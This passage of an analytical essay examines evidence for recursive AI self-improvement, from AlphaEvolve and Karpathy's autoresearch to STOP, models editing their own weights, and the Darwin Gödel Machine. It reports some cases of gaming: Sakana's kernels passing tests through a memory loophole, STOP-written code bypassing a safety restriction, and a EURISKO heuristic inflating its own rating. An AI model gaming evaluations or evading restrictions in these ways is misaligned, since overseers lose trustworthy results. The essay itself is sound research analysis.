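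These results partly support Christiano's view that developers rarely overlook large, easy improvements. Thousands of trials around well-studied designs usually brought small gains. But Primer's reported reduction in training compute was large, and researchers had used a poor learning rate for years when a better one would have doubled training speed. The searches also stayed close to known designs, so they provide little evidence about very different ones. AutoML-Zero searched more widely, but most of its search went into rediscovering known methods.

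The entry threshold for choosing among good designs is therefore very low, since random search can pass it. Deciding which designs are worth searching takes much more ability, and people did that in all of these projects. The self-trained optimizers could change their own weights, but people still chose their architecture, their practice tasks and how the loop selected winners. Their gains compounded while they were far worse than Adam, but VeLO, which was much stronger, failed to train another optimizer of its own design. Being able to improve its own weights was not enough to take an optimizer past the self-sustaining threshold.

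## Language models searching for faster code and better training for AI

STOKE and AutoML-Zero changed programs at random, and nearly every program they tried was useless. A language model has learned from large amounts of code and research, so it can propose the kinds of change an experienced programmer would try, and far fewer of its proposals fail outright. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) used several methods to tune the training of a small language model and counted the trials that ran out of memory. This happened in 56% of trials with random search, but only 5% when Claude Opus 4.6 edited the training code directly.

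### AlphaEvolve's gains on Google's own systems

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program to start from and an evaluator that scores programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database and combines them with the user's instructions to make a prompt.
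2. Language models respond to the prompt with changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The best of the correct programs go into the database, and later prompts draw on them.

The database also preserves some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. For step 2, AlphaEvolve uses a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger model to produce better ideas.

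Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports these gains on the company's own systems. A kernel here is a routine that does heavy arithmetic on an AI chip.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| A matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster |
| Gemini's training as a whole, thanks to that kernel | 1% less time |
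| FlashAttention, a kernel for the attention step in transformers | up to 32.5% faster |

The two Gemini figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of the training time. In that case, even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

The 1% matters most for self-improvement because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the saving returns to the system that found it. A rough k follows from the rule for a compiler that searches until its time runs out. Suppose Google spends all the saved time on more searching, and that gains grow in proportion to the search, which is generous. If s is the speed of training relative to the original, the next speed is

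1 + 0.01s.

The speed rises from 1.01 to 1.0101 and stops there. So k is about 0.01, a hundredth of what a self-sustaining loop needs. Adding the 0.7% from data-centre scheduling raises k only to about 0.017. The estimate leaves out any gain in Gemini's ability to propose changes, but 1% more training would hardly improve that ability.

AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This shortens each round of improvement but does not increase the gain from it.

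A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. One of its circuit designs had gone into the next generation of chips, and in two days it had found better rules for managing a cache, which had previously taken people months. The update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. The largest training gains came from customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and the software company Schrödinger made models of the forces between atoms train and run about four times as fast.

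Under the rule above, a doubling would bring k to 1, but Klarna's model takes no part in AlphaEvolve's search, so the gain does not improve that search. Gemini gained much less, probably because Google's engineers had already found most of the easy savings. The loop is also easy to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

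### AlphaTensor and the move to general search

Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor (2022) could search only for ways to multiply matrices. The standard method multiplies two 2×2 matrices using eight multiplications of numbers. Volker Strassen reduced this to seven in 1969, and his method can be applied twice to multiply 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaTensor treated the search as a game in which each move adds one multiplication, and was trained with reinforcement learning to finish in as few moves as possible. It found a method for 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications but works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

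Within days of the publication of AlphaTensor's results, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced its record of 96 multiplications for 5×5 matrices in binary arithmetic to 95. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, a case in which AlphaTensor had not improved on Strassen's algorithm.

AlphaEvolve got this result by rewriting a program that searches for multiplication methods. Over 15 successive changes, it altered the program's optimizer, its starting values and the quantity it tried to minimize. Superoptimizers had never improved a specialized search procedure without people choosing what they could adjust. AlphaEvolve, a general system, did so, although the procedure it improved was not its own.

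### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop called *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). A coding agent may edit only one file, which contains a small language model's design, optimizer and training procedure. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU. The agent keeps the change if the model then predicts unseen text better, and discards it otherwise. People write the agent's instructions, and the agent may not change the data or the evaluation. It can run about 100 experiments overnight.

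Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, during which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then tested the improvements together on a 24-layer one. According to the *Leaderboard* of nanochat, his open-source training project, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. He repeated the run five times, and the average score was comfortably above the target. This is good evidence that the agent had not just selected lucky results, although both models were small.

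A second round of autoresearch cut the training time to 1.65 hours, according to a guide by the software company Apidog. It saved about two-thirds as many hours as the first round. But this ratio is not k, because the faster training did not improve the agent. As Kahn points out, the agent was improving a different and much smaller model.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered automated machine learning, which companies had used for years. He replied that the old neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can search the internet. Ferreira and colleagues tested a closely related question by giving each method three runs on autoresearch's task, each with 24 hours of training time. The classical methods could adjust only 14 settings, within ranges that people had chosen. Two of them,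 CMA-ES and TPE, use the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next.

| Method | Trials that ran out of memory | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | – | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 1% | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 56% | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code | 12% | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 16% | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 5% | 0.9770 |
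| TPE | 11% | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 0.9739 |

Opus and TPE effectively tied, since the 0.0002 difference between their scores was far smaller than the variation from run to run. Karpathy was right that his agent does better than random search, but a well-designed classical method did just as well within its 14 settings, and combining the two approaches worked best.

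The table also shows that avoiding failures isn't enough to make much progress. Qwen hardly ever ran out of memory when it chose the 14 settings, but it stayed so close to the starting point that it gained almost nothing. Because crashes took less than 30 seconds each, random search still completed about 250 trials, compared with 287 for Opus. Most of Opus's advantage must have come from proposing better changes.

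### Changing the settings or changing how a model learns

An agent that is allowed to edit anything can still spend all its time adjusting settings. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that this matters for recursive self-improvement. Kernels can't get any faster once they reach the limits of the hardware, whereas a better learning rule can benefit every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent. That benefit isn't guaranteed, since the advantage of new optimizers over AdamW has often shrunk as models grew.

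In their benchmark, an agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the training code in one of ten research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm. The researchers then run the code from scratch without the agent for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator the agent never saw. A score of 0.1 means the new code does as well as the original, and 1.0 means a perfect result.

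Across 290 attempts by six systems, the average score was 0.166, and 124 attempts left the project worse than before. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores somewhat understate the results because a perfect score is impossible on some tasks. On one, it would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty.

The researchers used another language model to classify what each submission had changed. Of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 changed only settings such as the length of training or the learning rate. The other 122 changed the training objective, the rule for updating the model's weights, or the examples and feedback it learned from. Those 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes themselves may explain only part of the difference.

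Agents changed the learning process much more often when they reasoned more. Chi and colleagues varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons. Between the lowest and highest levels, the share of submissions that changed the learning process rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

A few submissions redefined the task:

- **Pruning.** The original code removed 70% of a language model's weights in one pass, which left it with a perplexity of 53.4. One agent chose the weights differently and then trained what remained to imitate the full model, which brought the perplexity down to about 13. Its first attempt had scored 572, and the agent traced the fault to a step that overwrote the first layer's input.
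- **Averaging.** The original code took a plain average of 72 image classifiers. One agent first built a test that scored a combination in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190. It then compared five methods and found two that raised accuracy from 68.8% to just over 70%.
- **Puzzles.** The original code used reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, and the model solved 17% of the test puzzles. The best submissions generated new puzzles, labelled every step with the best move and trained the model to copy it. Their models solved all of them.

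These gains are large, but they came from methods researchers already knew. The Sokoban solution also needs a program that can work out the best moves, which doesn't exist for most problems people want AI to solve. The averaging submission matters most for the entry threshold because earlier searches had struggled to improve anything that takes long to test, and this agent made its own test 500 times as fast.

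### Speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Changes that METR rated as shallow or moderate made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas contributed a further factor of about 1.5. This fits Hanson's view that progress comes mostly from many small insights, though one of the deep ideas was the Muon optimizer, which developers later used to train much larger models.

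*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 of these records, starting each time from the code for the previous one. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The best agent recovered 46% when given pseudocode and written explanations of the answer.

In another test, that agent had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. Its mistakes accumulated faster than its gains, so its progress did not compound even though the improvements were already known. These agents used models from early 2025 or before, such as o3-mini.

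By March 2026, four official records named an AI agent alongside a human contributor. METR rated none of the agents' ideas as deep, but it reached a similar conclusion about recent human records. One agent discovered that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

Agents then overtook people on a narrower version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes how two agents worked on this version for two weeks in spring 2026 and made about 10,000 runs. The table also includes starting figures from Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* and a later result from its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

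| Result | Training steps |
|---|---|
| Standard Muon optimizer | 3,500 |
| Best public record at the start | 3,225 |
| Human result the agents had to beat | 2,990 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 2,950 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 2,930 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, later in 2026 | 2,726 |

The later test consisted of 153 runs by 18 models, and Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the longest lasted eight days. Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours, so it was still finding improvements long after the first day.

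The entry threshold also depends on cost. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement on the speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. The two agents in the spring experiment used about 14,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $35,000 at $2.50 an hour, not counting the cost of running the language models. The better agent cut the step count by 9%. At METR's rate, a 9% improvement would take about $23,000 of human labour, plus the computing for people's own experiments. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that agents were not yet much cheaper than people.

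### A test that rewarded doing nothing

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard software. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, noted that some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. According to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user found that the system's code ran three times slower.

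*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, explains how such cheating can work. A test runs the original code, then runs the new kernel and compares their answers. A kernel that does nothing will pass if the computer gives it the memory that the original has just used, because the correct answer is still there. It also runs very fast because it does no work.

Sakana acknowledged the fault and said it would revise its claims. Its researchers published a stricter way to test kernels later that year, and the Stanford group also tightened its tests. The case shows why a stronger improver needs a stronger evaluator. Random changes would rarely find such a loophole, but a language model can use knowledge of how GPUs manage memory to find it quickly.

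### What people still fix in advance

| System | What the language model could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | a program | the problem, the first version and the evaluator |
| autoresearch | one file with the model, optimizer and training procedure | the data, the evaluation and the five-minute limit |
| AI4AI-Bench | all of a project's training code | the starting model, the evaluator and the time limits |
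| Prime Intellect's speedruns | the optimizer, schedules, starting weights and some settings | the model, the data and the target |

The work people do to set up a search can be most of the total work. Google DeepMind set up most of AlphaEvolve's experiments on over 50 mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that subject-matter experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

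Within about a year, agents went from failing to reproduce known speedups to setting records on a similar task, and people began letting them change entire training procedures. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People still choose the problem and decide what counts as success.

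The language model proposing the changes also stayed the same throughout each search, and most of the gains were in kernel speed or the efficiency of training small models rather than in the language model itself. The clearest exception is the 1% saving in Gemini's training time.

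## Whether weaker models can improve their own design at all

To find the minimum ability a model needs to improve its own design, researchers have to give models of different ability the same task and see at what point their changes start to help. Since 2023, several groups have done this with language models that revise the code that calls them, their own answers or their own weights. The weaker models usually gained nothing or got worse, but how able a model had to be depended heavily on how easily and reliably its changes could be tested.

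### When a change is worth trying

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why testing matters so much. Suppose a proposed change is good with probability p, and a good change brings a gain g. A bad change gets past the evaluator with probability q and then does harm h. Each trial costs c, whatever the result. If good changes always pass, the average net gain per trial is

pg − (1 − p)qh − c,

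which is positive when

p > (c + qh) / (g + qh).

The table gives the share of good proposals an improver needs when g = 1 and h = 5.

| Cost of a trial (c) | Bad changes that pass (q) | Good proposals needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 67% |

Superoptimizers have fast, reliable checks, so their conditions are like those in the first row, which is why blind guessing can produce a net gain. Karpathy's agent made about 20 improvements in 700 experiments, a p of about 3%. At c = 0.01, an improver with that success rate makes a net gain only if it accepts fewer than about one in 260 bad changes.

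Agents are much harder to test. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker et al., 2026) measures how well language models improve the scaffold around another model, which it calls a harness. It notes that running many trials can replace reasoning about any one change when each trial takes few resources, but not when trials are resource-intensive and noisy. One of its tasks has 36 problems for checking candidates, and the starting agent solves about a quarter of the problems in a similar set. If the results are independent, a change that lowers the true success rate by five points will look like an improvement about three times in ten. Even if bad changes hurt no more than good ones help (h = 1), the improver then needs p above 24%. Using four times as many problems would lower this only to about 17%, because each trial would also take four times the resources.

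A bad change to an improver can do more harm than a bad change to a sorting routine, because the damaged improver goes on to propose the next change.

### STOP and the models that made themselves worse

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran the first test of this kind with language models. Their system improves a scaffold and leaves the model's weights alone:

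1. It starts with a short program, the seed improver. Given any program and a way to score it, the seed improver asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score.
2. The improver then works on its own code. To score a candidate improver, the system has it improve a solution to a practice task and measures how good the result is.
3. The version it returns becomes the improver for the next round.

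The practice task was to learn a hidden rule from examples, some of which had wrong labels. The rule uses some of the positions in a string of ten bits, and the correct label records whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. A program has to predict the correct labels of new strings, and guessing gets half of them right.

With GPT-4, the average score on new examples began at about 61% and rose over the first three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds, on five other tasks. It beat the seed improver on all five, though by very different amounts. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a type of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem.

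With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 was worse than GPT-4 at improving the improver, even though it started with a higher score on the practice task under the seed improver, 65% against 61%. GPT-4 started lower mainly because it tried more complicated solutions that ran out of time, such as training a neural network.

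GPT-3.5's ideas were mostly reasonable, but it often implemented them badly. In one kind of failure, the new improver replaced text at random, with a small chance of damaging each line. If that chance is 2%, a ten-line program survives intact 82% of the time and a 60-line program only 30% of the time. The change passed the test because it did little harm to the short practice solutions, but it then damaged the improver's own, longer code. In other runs, most of the proposed changes were so harmful that the system selected an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged, and progress stopped. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly because it made mostly trivial edits, such as rewording the prompt or adding documentation.

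In 10,000 attempts to improve the seed improver, GPT-4 wrote code that bypassed a safety restriction 0.42% of the time, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. An early version of the scoring code also had a bug that let programs reach an "accuracy" of over 1,000% by returning answers in the wrong format. A more capable model may raise both p and q unless the evaluator improves too.

Three models from 2023 or earlier don't provide enough evidence to locate a threshold precisely. Zelikman and colleagues also suggest that a better scaffold or a larger budget might help weaker models. If so, the threshold depends on the whole system, not just the language model.

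### Models that edit their own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) tested this more directly, using four Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model received its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python session in which it could change the weights. It could run itself 20 times, either to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems or to read its hidden states, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The researchers blocked all ordinary training, so the model had to work out every change itself.

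Each session was scored on six steps. The model had to write code that mostly ran, run itself, test its edits, read its own hidden states, act on its test results, and finally produce an edit that made it better on new problems.

| | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B, first session | 27B, second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs that failed | 90% | 12% | 37% | 25% | 12% |
| Tests of its edits | 0 | 17 | 18 | 5 | 15 |
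| Hidden-state readings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Steps reached | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Result on new problems | no edit | withdrew its edits | 47.5% → 0% | withdrew its edit | 57.2% → 58.3% |

All four models started with the same visible fault of running out of tokens before finishing many of their answers. The 2B model wrote that it had no "actual neural network weights" to edit. The 4B model guessed at edits, including adding random noise to its weights. In its tests, the unedited version solved 40–50% of the problems and the edited version solved none, but the model kept adding edits until it had changed 240 sets of weights, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show whether the edits had made it worse. It submitted an edit that left it unable to solve any new problems.

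Most of the edits the 27B model proposed were also bad, but it dropped them when they failed its tests. In its second session, it compared its hidden states on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of tokens. It first edited the late layers, where the states differed most, and performed worse. A small edit to layer 8 then passed all three of its tests.

A model might fail a session because it lacks the ability or because no simple edit would help. To distinguish these cases, Fan and colleagues gave each model a copy of itself that they had damaged by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, so they knew a repair existed. They told the model only that some values were corrupted.

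The 27B model found the damaged matrix by comparing the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than 163 in any other. The model then capped extreme weights in that matrix and in 19 undamaged ones, and the copy went from solving nothing to solving 33.0% of new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought the copy to 55.0%, so capping the other 19 lost much of the benefit.

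None of the smaller models repaired its copy. The 9B model had all the access it needed, and its code even printed a figure that identified the damaged matrix, about eight times as large as for any other matrix, but the model did not use it. This is evidence against the introspection proposal's claim that self-access is the threshold.

### How much the weight-editing result supports

The largest gain came in a later set of eight sessions with the 27B model. These sessions used tests that needed less compute, and the researchers' software checked each edit on practice problems the model could not see before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted nothing in five sessions and submitted edits in the other three, which raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The best edit, a gain of 6.6 points, changed one setting by the same amount in 48 layers.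 With that edit, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. That 7.5-point drop could account for the whole gain, so the edit may have helped the model finish its answers more than it helped the model reason.

Fan and colleagues describe the model as getting better over the eight sessions, but each session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three independent edits would by chance come out in rising order one time in six. The experiment therefore bears on the entry threshold but gives no estimate of k.

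It also doesn't show that the threshold lies between 9 and 27 billion parameters. All the models belong to one family, and each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights and one on a damaged copy. The 27B model also withdrew its edit at the token limit that all four sizes shared. It succeeded only after the researchers cut the limit to a quarter, which made each test faster and let the model run 15 tests instead of five. The researchers never tried the lower limit with the smaller models. The 27B model submitted an edit in only 4 of 12 sessions on its own weights, counting two sessions under an earlier version of the rules.

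Still, bad luck doesn't seem to explain the smaller models' failures. Making tests easier to run would not have helped the 4B model much, since it ignored the results of the 17 it ran. A strict evaluator could have stopped the 9B model from damaging itself, but would not have given it a good edit to submit. By contrast, the 27B model could still improve despite a low p because it accepted few bad edits.

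### Whether a model can judge its own work

A model often has no outside evaluator and has to judge its own work. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang et al., 2024) measures how much this helps. A model answers each question 128 times, rates the answers and keeps those it rates highly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. A gap of zero means the ratings contain no useful information, but if the gap is above zero, the model can improve by training on the answers it keeps.

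On mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less under nearly every rating method, even though they solved some of the problems. The contrast between model sizes was sharpest on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained essentially nothing, even though a completed grid is much easier to check than to produce. The 72B model's accuracy nearly tripled, from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suggest that checking also takes some reasoning, and that models have probably seen many checked mathematics solutions in training but few checked Sudoku grids.

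With some rating methods, the gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model when measured as a share of the room left for improvement, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. The rating method also mattered a great deal. With the best cut-off, the 0.5B model gained 3.4 points by keeping the answers it rated most likely to be correct, more than the 72B model gained with the same method. So even these experiments don't show that small models cannot improve themselves. On factual questions, hardly any model gained, whatever its size, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

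When Song and colleagues swapped the raters, they found that the same rater helped a stronger model less, because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot. If an improver gets better but its evaluator doesn't, further improvement may therefore become harder.

When the process was repeated with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. If greater ability were bringing these models closer to a self-sustaining threshold, the larger ones should have taken longer to level off. However, no new information entered the process, which may have limited all of them equally.

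### Whether the threshold comes from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities seem to appear abruptly in larger models because of the measure researchers chose. In their example of addition, described in Quanta Magazine, larger models seem to acquire the ability suddenly if only a completely correct sum counts, but improve gradually if each correct digit counts.

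The same could happen with self-improvement, which takes many steps. Suppose an edit works only if the model gets ten steps right in a row:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that the edit works |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady rise in skill produces a late, steep rise in success. If the model family in the weight-editing experiment is judged only by whether it improved itself, the first three sizes fail and the fourth succeeds. The experiment's ladder gives partial credit, and on it the four sizes score 0, 3, 4 and 6, which looks much more gradual. The ladder is a rough measure, though, because the 9B model scored above the 4B model only by reading its hidden states once, and the two scored the same on damaged copies.

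Partial credit does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested two standard sets of exam questions with continuous measures, including the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply only once the model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether a jump remains depends on the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for internal measures of progress that change before the visible jump, which is roughly what the ladder provides.

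The objection also applies only to how abrupt the threshold is. Net gain can still rise above zero at some point even if every underlying skill improves smoothly. All-or-nothing scoring has a practical basis in this case, because one wrong step out of ten in an edit can leave a model unable to answer anything, whereas a sum with one wrong digit out of ten is still nearly correct.

Accuracy after the edit is a graded measure, but it did not rise smoothly with size. The 2B model did itself no harm because it could not make an edit, while the 4B and 9B models made edits that destroyed their ability to solve problems. STOP showed a milder version of this, with GPT-3.5's ambitious changes doing more damage than Mixtral's trivial ones. Below the entry threshold, a more capable model can do itself more harm because it can make larger changes but cannot yet judge them.

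### A bar that rises with the design

By 2026 the leading models were well past the entry threshold for improving simple scaffolds. Ursekar and colleagues had five of them, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, rewrite another model's scaffold for four tasks, such as answering questions from office documents. Each run allowed a limited number of tests, and the researchers scored the resulting scaffold on unseen problems. Over 180 runs, every combination of model, coding tool and task showed a gain on average. For two model families, they also tested five successive releases from an eight-month period. The gains mostly rose from one release to the next, so the ability grew gradually on this graded measure.

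The gains depended far more on how good the scaffold was at the start. On two tasks, the researchers repeated the experiment with three starting scaffolds:

| Task | Starting scaffold | Starting score | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | non-working stub | 0% | 31.0 |
| General questions | OpenCode, an existing coding agent | 47.5% | 8.6 |
| General questions | working research agent | 59.6% | 0.9 |
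| Command-line jobs | non-working stub | 0% | 30.9 |
| Command-line jobs | simple loop | 24.1% | 10.0 |
| Command-line jobs | OpenCode | 38.0% | 1.2 |

The models closed 31% of the gap to a perfect score when they started from the stub, but only about 2% when they started from the best scaffolds. Less room to improve therefore doesn't fully explain the smaller gains.

Strong scaffolds can sometimes improve by more. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that raised Kimi K3's score from 69 to 79 out of 89 tasks for about $50 of computing. But it does not report a test on unseen tasks, where the gain might be smaller. In 115 of 162 runs on HarnessOpt-Bench, the final scaffold's score on unseen problems was lower than the best score from the model's search.

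On three of the four tasks, every improved scaffold also lost part of its advantage when used with a model it had not been built for. A system that replaces its language model every few months would therefore have to redo some of the work of improving its scaffold.

A self-improving system always starts from its best design so far, so the entry threshold rises as the system gets better. In the simple model above, with c = 0.01 and q = 1%, an improver needs 6% of its proposals to be good when a good change brings a gain of 1, and 40% when the remaining good changes bring only 0.1.

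## Whether an improved improver makes better improvements

If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, a loop can keep its pace only if the improver gets better too. Several groups have built agents that solve more problems after rewriting themselves, but that alone doesn't show that the agents have become better at rewriting agents.

### Measuring k by swapping improvers

A swap test, in which the old and new versions improve the same design on the same budget, can also give a figure for k. Suppose the old version once improved itself by g₀, and the new version, starting from the same old design, achieves a gain of g₁. The upgrade was worth g₀ and made a further g₁ − g₀ possible, so

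k = (g₁ − g₀) / g₀.

Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler makes itself 20% faster, and the faster copy gets a 24% speedup from the same source code. That gives k = 0.04/0.20 = 0.2, as before. For k to reach 1, the new version must gain twice as much as the old one.

### EURISKO's rules about rules

Lenat's EURISKO could rewrite its own heuristics (rules of thumb). It began with a heuristic for looking at extreme cases and later had one for looking at cases close to the extremes.

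Lenat used EURISKO to win the 1981 championship at Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. EURISKO also came up with some new three-dimensional components for microchips.

One of the bad heuristics that Lenat had to prune earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. This was possible because the heuristics could edit the records that determined their own ratings.

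In 1984, Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown attributed the limits of such programs to their notation. Lenat's earlier program AM had explored mathematics by making small changes to short definitions in the programming language Lisp. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a changed definition often described another meaningful concept. Heuristics are longer and less tidy, and the same kind of change usually ruined them. Most of the thought behind EURISKO went into finding a notation in which heuristics could still work after such changes.

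Yudkowsky blamed the improver, arguing that EURISKO's changes were either blind or followed simple rules, and that it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. Both explanations imply that the share of good proposals falls as the program moves away from its starting point. Language models are evidence for Yudkowsky's explanation, since they make useful edits to ordinary Python code, which nobody designed for self-modification. They also fit Lenat's conclusion that such a program needs far more knowledge of the world. He spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand.

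### Changing only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The program contains a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about its surroundings and a utility function, which measures success over the program's lifetime. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now has higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. Once the searcher finds both, the program carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

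A Gödel machine that leaves its program alone keeps searching for rewrites, so the proof must show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. The proof must also account for how the rewrite affects every later self-modification. If its axioms are right, the machine therefore never accepts a change that helps now but makes it a worse improver overall. A swap test has to detect such changes by measurement.

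The drawback is that the machine can't use any improvement it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but search time is a bigger obstacle in practice. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and each further instruction in a program cuts its share. With 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁴ of the time. Schmidhuber treats this delay as a constant, because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, and relies on early rewrites to reduce it. Some of those may be easy to prove. For instance, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines almost certainly saves more time than the rewrite takes.

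Researchers can rarely prove that a change to a coding agent will improve it. For example, nobody can derive from axioms how a language model will respond to a new testing tool, which may help in one setting and confuse the model in another. Researchers therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark. This let them consider a huge number of changes they couldn't prove beneficial, but they accepted that some harmful ones would get through.

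### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and repeats three steps 80 times:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
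3. The system tests the child on coding problems and puts it in the archive if it can still edit code.

The language model inside the agent never changes. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

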